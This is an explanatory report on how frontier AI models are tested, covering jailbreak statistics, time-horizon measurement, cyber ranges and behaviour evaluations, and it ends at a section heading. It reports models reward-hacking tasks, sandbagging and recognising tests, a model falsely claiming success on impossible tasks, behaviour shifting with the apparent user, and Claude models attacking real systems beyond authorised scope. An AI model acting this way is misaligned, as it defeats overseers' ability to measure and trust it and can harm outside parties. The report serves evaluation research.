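Expert teams are better suited to pre-release tests of whether a determined attacker could break a particular model. They can spend hours on a single defence and change their approach as they learn how it responds. AISI's teams can sometimes see how the filters score each attempt, which an outside attacker cannot. These advantages make their work a hard test of the defence but a poor estimate of what an ordinary criminal could do.

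Bug bounties pay outsiders for attacks on a system, often one already in use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI invited or selected researchers to look for a single jailbreak that would solve a whole series of biological safety challenges. Because this search takes place after launch, it can catch weaknesses that appear when new techniques spread or the company changes its filters. An unclaimed reward is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong, few people may have tried, or the reward may have been too small for the work involved. Bounty reports would be much easier to use if they stated how many people took part and roughly how long they spent.

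### How much a failed attack proves

Suppose testers make *n* attempts and every one fails. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. If *p* were any higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

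If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. After 300 attempts with no successes, the true success rate could still be 1%.

A 1% success rate per attempt matters because an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Testers could therefore see 300 attacks in a row fail against a model that most attackers would break within 100 tries.

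In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking the chemical misuse safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed about 76% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and almost always against Gemini 4 Neon.

FAR.AI's comparison comes closer than most tests to meeting the independence assumption. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. An experienced red-teamer then built another 500 from the same blocks. The table counts the attacks that were universal in at least one area of harm.

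| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For the last two models, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of universal jailbreaks in the random pool. The pool held more than 100 million possible attacks, so as many as 300,000 could still be universal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, therefore describes the result as a floor and not a certificate of security. The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's own tools, not the attack's market price.

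Real attackers look at what the model refused, guess why, and change their next attempt accordingly, so their attempts are not random draws. Their chance of success rises as they go, and it may jump from almost nothing to nearly 100% for every later request once they find a universal jailbreak. Experience helps even without feedback from the model. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the attacks in the random set were universal, compared with 77% in the expert's set, although the expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model.

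The testers' attempts can also fail to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one idea are closer to a single attempt than to 300, because whatever stops the first will probably stop the rest. Using *n* = 300 in the formula would then give a bound that is far too reassuring. AISI's experts took six hours to develop their attack on GPT-5.5, so a team that stopped after five hours might have reported a long run of failures and no universal jailbreak.

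The two kinds of test can give very different results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found some in every round of testing before launch. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, whereas AISI's experts were free to adapt theirs. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, since FAR.AI tested in July, after OpenAI had dealt with the attacks AISI reported.

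Attack attempts are not always independent of one another, and this sometimes favours the defender. If a company bans an account after ten suspicious requests, the attacker may never get to make a hundred. Safeguard tests often leave out the effect of bans because the company has approved the testers' accounts. But an attacker can get around bans by opening new accounts, or by developing the attack on a less well-defended model and using only the finished version on the target.

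For these reasons, readers can learn little from a failed attack campaign unless they know how many different approaches the testers tried, how long they spent, and whether they could adapt to the model's responses. An upper bound from the 3/*n* rule is worth adding only when the attempts were roughly a random sample.

### Results with and without safeguards

How much harm a successful attack would do depends on what the model can do without its safeguards, which even a thorough attack test cannot show. A new jailbreak or a theft of the weights creates a serious danger only if the safeguards were blocking a dangerous ability.

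Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, illustrated this with four models that are now old. They measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

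Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, so on that measure alone they looked the same as o1. Their knowledge scores were lower, at 55% and 45% respectively. Someone who stole o1 and removed its refusals would have gained more than someone who did the same with Gemini. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute. They present the exercise as a demonstration, not a formal risk assessment.

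Comparing the two conditions also shows how much a jailbreak worsens the model's answers. Some attacks get an answer but distort it, and a distorted answer about a weapon may be useless. AISI therefore compares the answers it extracts with those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, and it found the extracted answers nearly as accurate. Penligent relays a similar finding for the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, which appeared to leave the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks intact.

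A safeguard result also goes out of date when models become more capable. If testers report only that 2% of attacks succeed, that figure may stay the same from one model to the next while each success becomes much more dangerous. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart both a launch version and a version with reduced refusals, so the institutes could test safeguards and capabilities separately.

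Publishing a detailed account of what an unprotected model can do might attract the people the safeguards are meant to stop. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper on FAR.AI's website, proposes requiring companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies, with a lower minimum standard for public disclosure.

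## Tests of dangerous capabilities

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards and set it tasks to find out what an attacker would gain by getting past them. For cyberattacks, they have it try to break into a simulated computer network. For biological weapons, they mostly ask it questions that laboratory specialists find hard. They test how well it works alone by giving it longer and longer software projects and noting the length at which it starts to fail.

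### How METR calculates a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. At the time, models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR first times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, METR treats it as a four-hour task, because four is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. Another person who gave up after ten hours would not affect the figure. The suite has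 228 tasks with about four human attempts each, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used a value from an expert instead.

METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that look like cheating, and several people review those runs. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

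The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and the slope *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because the logarithms have base 2, each unit in the bracket is one doubling of task length. METR fits *h* and *b* to the model's successes and failures.

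If a model has a horizon of 6 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.8, its chance of success on a 12-hour task, which is one doubling longer than the horizon, is 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 31%. For a 3-hour task it is 69%. At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8, so *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) equals ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 1.73 doublings, and 6 hours halved 1.73 times is about 1.8 hours. The same arithmetic puts the 99% horizon at under seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

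A 50% success rate can also hide a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can keep running. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

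### Cheating, noise and tasks that have become too easy

METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. When METR stopped counting those as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's advice to evaluators. At recent rates of progress, that difference amounts to about four months of improvement.

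The lower figure could be an underestimate, since a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task legitimately if the shortcut had not been there. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) also suspects that the cheating rate depends partly on how its prompts and task instructions are worded.

The human completion times are also uncertain. METR's recruits are new to the project, so they probably take longer than someone who does that work every day. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, making hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either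 direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, since an error that stretches all horizons by the same factor doesn't alter the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger recruits did the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Nguyen and Fithian dispute the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. When they refitted the public data with a more flexible curve, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. A model's horizon could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters mainly for the history of the trend, since the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

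The more serious problem for current models is that METR's standard suite no longer has enough hard tasks. The method needs tasks that the model fails, because if a model solved everything, a horizon of 1,000 hours would fit the results about as well as one of 100. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein said of that result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A few long tasks can also have too much influence on the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model could raise its horizon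 by getting some of them right through luck or overfitting (training that fits those particular tasks too closely).

On November 20, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is reportedly doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

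The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff's opinion is less objective than an automatic test, but strict marking is unlikely to explain why they found no useful designs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found a similar divide earlier in the year. Models could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

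METR is also trying a method that doesn't depend on finding tasks a model fails. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The result covers only one task and measures what people achieve with a model rather than what the model can do alone.

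### Breaking into a simulated network

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of progress than the improvement on The Last Ones, which could be due to luck with only ten attempts per version.

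The results depend heavily on how much computing the testers pay for. When AISI raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget tested. Stopping at 10 million tokens would have greatly understated the model's hacking ability. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost of one success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $100 and one in ten works, an attacker pays $1,000 on average for each success. A criminal gang could easily afford that, even though a 10% success rate sounds low.

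AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on one of them, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find, and its security controls are stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

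Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule for failed attacks. But once two models always solve a range, it can show which is the better hacker only by time and cost. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer.

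A result like this helps a developer judge whether a model has reached one of its own danger thresholds. OpenAI puts a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at this level. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second condition, since it is one simulated network and not many real systems.

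Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model got full marks on short challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but Irregular did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with expert assessments quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which say that the same model, without its safeguards, ran code of its choice in hardened browsers through unknown flaws. Part of the disagreement is probably about what "hardened" means. If evaluators listed the defences their targets had, threshold decisions that depend on the word would be easier to check.

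Irregular also tested evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Together with METR's finding about stealth, this suggests that models' ability to get into networks has improved much faster than their ability to go unnoticed.

### Biology tests and what model reports leave out

A tester can let a model attack a fake company, but most biology tests are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols and compares their scores with those of human experts. A score well below the experts' suggests that the model would add little to what an attacker could learn from an expert. The tests can no longer give that reassurance once a model outscores the experts, as GPT-5.6 did on SecureBio's four knowledge tests. They also don't establish that a novice could do the physical work with the model's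 help. Human uplift studies test this, but they are slower.

Small changes in a test's format can hide progress. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, which requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling.

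*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three developers' reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a checklist called STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) to assess whether each report contained what an outsider needs to judge the result of each chemistry or biology test. STREAM covers why the test matters, how the developer built and graded it, how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's ability, the scores, how they compare with human performance, and how the developer interpreted the results. Two of the three authors usually graded each test separately before the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

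At least one report satisfied 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but no report satisfied that many for any single test. Gemini's report satisfied at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, even in part, and Claude Opus 4's satisfied at most 11 of 23. No report gave an example question, fully described its elicitation methods, or stated what result would have disproved its conclusion about the model. Anthropic described one private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and steps towards making them. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the correct answers are textbook facts or plans.

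Gemini's report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

Developers wrote all three reports before STREAM existed, and the models are long out of date, so the scores don't measure current practice. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so most others probably left out more.

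### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance covers similar topics for tests in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. OpenAI asks evaluators to state what kind of claim a test supports, because each kind needs a different harness.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build | Tools, elicitation methods, budget, time and cost |
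| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared setup and its known limits |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack for the attacker in question | Safeguard settings, attack method and effort allowed |

Evaluators can draw wrong conclusions when they use a test designed for one claim to support another. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness compacted earlier work to keep the relevant details available. A harness without that feature might be fair for comparing two models, but it would understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

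METR's time horizon is mainly used to compare models, so consistent measurement matters more than getting the best possible performance from each one. In January 2026, METR changed its task suite and the software that runs the tests. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Without this check, readers could have attributed differences caused by the new test to the models themselves.

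Besides reward hacking, OpenAI lists refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) as problems that can make a score misleading. Refusals are the easiest to deal with, because evaluators can count and report them. If evaluators mark refusals as wrong answers without saying so, a model with strong safeguards appears to lack the knowledge being tested.

Contamination means that the model has already seen the answers or can look them up during the test. It is a particular problem with public tests, including those that use known software flaws, because descriptions of those flaws circulate online. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task it has not yet worked on. To test hacking, OpenAI built a version of the ExploitBench test around flaws from June to August 2026, which were too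 recent for the model to have learned about in training.

A broken task may have a wrong answer key, a missing file or a scoring rule that requires something not in the instructions. It can make a capable model fail, or let a weak one find the answer without solving the task. If every model and every person fails a task, it may be broken or just very hard. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out which, and OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples in every assessment.

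OpenAI has a stake in this advice because it is advising the people who test its own products. Much of the advice would raise scores on dangerous capabilities, which a company that only wanted to look safe would not recommend, but high scores for hacking and coding also help sell a model. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own product. This is reasonable for measuring what its customers can do, but it gives the company control over part of the setup. OpenAI assigns nearly all the reporting duties to evaluators, and doesn't discuss how much time a developer should give them or its own right to approve what they publish.

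### Why a score is usually a lower bound

If a model completes a difficult attack on a simulated network without cheating, it can carry out attacks of that kind. A failure proves much less, because most common testing mistakes make a model look weaker than it is, and someone with more money or patience than the tester may get better results from it. OpenAI accepts this and recommends that evaluators describe a result as a lower-bound estimate when performance is still improving at the largest budget tested.

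Test results are usually lower bounds on a model's capabilities, and the main exceptions are results inflated by reward hacking or contamination. GPT-5.4's 13-hour time horizon included runs in which the model had hacked the task, so the estimate was not a useful lower bound until METR removed those runs.

A lower bound also applies only to the kind of task tested. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that models do worse on messier work and when people judge the whole result. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

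The benchmark side of Naam's comparison uses estimates converted from a different index into METR-style hours, not METR's own measurements, and the conversion adds error. But even if the true gap is much smaller, a one-week horizon does not guarantee that the model can replace a researcher for a week. The gap is less reassuring about misuse. An attacker can often tell at once whether a break-in has worked, so hacking is closer than most research to the kind of work these tests measure reliably.

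## Tests of model behaviour, and incidents during testing

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it admits that it failed a task or stays within its instructions. Evaluators call this tendency the model's propensity. Capability tests don't measure it. A model that is very good at hacking could still never attack anything without permission, while a less skilled model could attempt unauthorised attacks whenever a task gets difficult.

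Evaluators usually invent a situation in which a model could benefit from misbehaving. They give it a goal, some tools and an obstacle, then examine its actions and, if the developer lets them, its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had models work as coding assistants for an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It found none in three Anthropic models, but added that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might not catch this.

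Methods for testing behaviour are less settled than those for testing capabilities. OpenAI left propensity tests out of its May 2026 advice to evaluators, partly because a harness that supports longer work may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour appear.

### What goes wrong when a model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises this may sandbag (deliberately underperform) in a capability test or behave better than it otherwise would in a behaviour test, either of which makes it look safer than it is.

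Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and never misbehaves when it recognises one, but otherwise misbehaves at rate *r*. Evaluators will then observe misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − *a*)*r*. If they observe a rate of 1%, *r* is 2% if the model recognised half of the tests and 20% if it recognised 95%. Evaluators rarely know *a*. They can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

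### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging before its release in April 2026. According to OpenAI, Apollo gave the model a context in which high scores might lead the developer to remove the model's knowledge or block its deployment. A model that prioritised deployment over honesty would therefore have had a reason to get answers wrong. Apollo also tested the model without this incentive for comparison.

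OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two versions of a question-and-answer test, and 99.6% on a third test in which the model had an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo Research had evaluated that did not sandbag on any task of this type. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes its predecessor, GPT-5, underperforming to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

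The reasoning traces make the result harder to interpret. On the third test, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. In some traces, the model explicitly called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". Recognising the test could give the model a reason to avoid a low score, which would count against it.

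The gap between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive revealed to the model that it was being tested. This is a problem because evaluators can't find out whether a model would sandbag to protect itself without giving it a reason to. They could make the reason less obvious, for instance by putting it in a document the model comes across while working, but the model might then miss it.

Visible suspicion can't fully explain the high scores. If each sample was one answer, only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model still got more than 99% of those samples right. So either GPT-5.5 had little tendency to sandbag in this setting, or it also recognised the test in many samples where its reasoning showed little sign of it.

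When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, it falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. This finding is easier to rely on than the sandbagging result, because a model that knows it is being tested would probably lie less often. Apollo concluded that it had no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models, but this does not show that the risk is low.

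### When awareness becomes too strong, or too quiet

Evaluation awareness has complicated Apollo's work since at least 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, it could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ivanov notes in a forum post quoting Anthropic's report on the model that strong evaluation awareness was one of the reasons. Apollo also had little time, having received its first version of the model only twelve days before the release. In May, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen.

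A fall in how often a model mentions tests isn't necessarily good news, because the model may still reason about how it will be graded. According to the trade publication Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests less often than GPT-5.5, but at the same level of reasoning effort it reasoned about its grading criteria more often. Apollo could see that reasoning, so Forkast goes too far in concluding that the model has learned to hide its awareness of being tested.

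Researchers at OpenAI ran Apollo's scenarios on an experimental model late in its training. Even with its full reasoning, they had difficulty telling whether the model thought it was in a test, because it reasoned so elaborately about the purpose of the exercise.

### Same task, different user

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce published an experiment on a related ability, which they call user awareness. They kept the tasks fixed and changed only who the user appeared to be. Coding tools often give a model information about who the user is. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, includes a logged-in user's email address in the model's input.

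The experiment used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Each identity appeared in an email address, a folder name and a short memory file. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to borderline requests. For each task, Claude received the same set of about 100 items under every identity, so any consistent difference between groups came from the identity.

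With the well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. These effects were small, but they were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, the share of trials in which it reasoned before answering rose by 25 points, and the share of her borderline requests it treated as suspicious fell by 7.3 points. Zhong and colleagues stress that none of this reflects on the people named.

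A further test compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 showed lower confidence with Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The identities with the largest effect differ between models, however, and Askell ranked only 45th on the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, yet their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among recent models, at 63%. In the main experiment, which used two Claude Sonnet models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. But when Zhong and colleagues repeated the self-prediction task with reasoning switched off, confidence dropped by about the same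 amount. The identity can therefore affect an answer without passing through any written reasoning, and an evaluator who reads the traces would find no sign of it.

The effect probably doesn't extend to every kind of test. Zhong and colleagues chose their tasks after a pilot and dropped several that showed no effect, including one in which the model judged whether other models had reward-hacked. The dropped tasks tended to have more objective answers. The experiment also mostly measured what models report about themselves and how they grade, not how they act in long or dangerous tasks.

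The invented employees of AI organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction as the famous names, so an outside evaluator who logs in with a work address may slightly change the result. Evaluators could repeat part of each test under several ordinary identities and check whether the results agree. Made-up names and companies, however, can't show how a model treats the real people it recognises.

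### Should evaluators sample real use instead?

A model may act differently in a test, so one alternative is to look at what it does outside tests. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors can't trust test environments alone and must find a way to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the identity experiment, objects that observing models outside tests "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

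Chiodo's proposal directly addresses the problem in Apollo's test, since real users rarely behave like evaluators. Steinhardt objects mainly that a sample of real use contains only what people have already asked a model to do, so by the time a serious failure appears in it, someone may already have been harmed. Detecting rare failures also requires very large samples, which only the developer has.

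OpenAI has tested new models by taking real conversations with an older model, removing the last response and having the new model write a replacement. In coding work, the new model might change real files or systems, so OpenAI built a simulator that imitates the responses of outside tools. When a GPT-5.4 model was shown a real record and a simulated one, it picked the real one 52.5% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. That is encouraging, although a more capable model under test might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

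Using this method, OpenAI estimated before release that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in internal coding work, almost entirely in minor ways. More serious misbehaviour, level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, appeared in 0.01% of cases for both models. The automated monitor that assigned these levels is good at finding known problems, but OpenAI also tested it on a simulated new one by removing a category of misbehaviour from its instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases at level 3 or above. Staff mainly review levels 3 and 4, so they could miss many unfamiliar failures.

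This answers part of Steinhardt's objection, because OpenAI gets its results before the new model reaches the public. But the situations still come from how people used an older model. A new model that can work alone for a day will get jobs that nobody would have given its predecessor. Evaluators need to invent scenarios for those jobs, and to sample real use to find the scenarios they missed.

### Four incidents in a partner's cyber tests

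Incidents during testing also provide evidence about model behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems while taking cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions, as is normal in such tests.

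Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. That search relied on an AI agent to find relevant records, and it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and the set contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

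Preparing records for an outsider revealed the January case, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The larger search is reassuring mainly about incidents that resemble the known ones. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case because they accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. The larger search did find that case again, but a reviewer that accepts such claims may have dismissed others.

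In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. By then its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models were shown.

The models differed considerably. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying, continued its attack when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. A third, unreleased model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. It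 carried on in most reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck, and a single transcript would have been misleading, at least for this model.

Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its audits before release. It had never tested models on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added such a test, but expects other gaps to remain.

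None of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Stating the limits would have made the results easier to interpret, because any model that exceeded them would clearly have misbehaved. Without stated limits, a model may have misunderstood the task. Somebody should also have checked from inside the test environment that the connection was closed.

### AISI's incident with Claude Mythos 5

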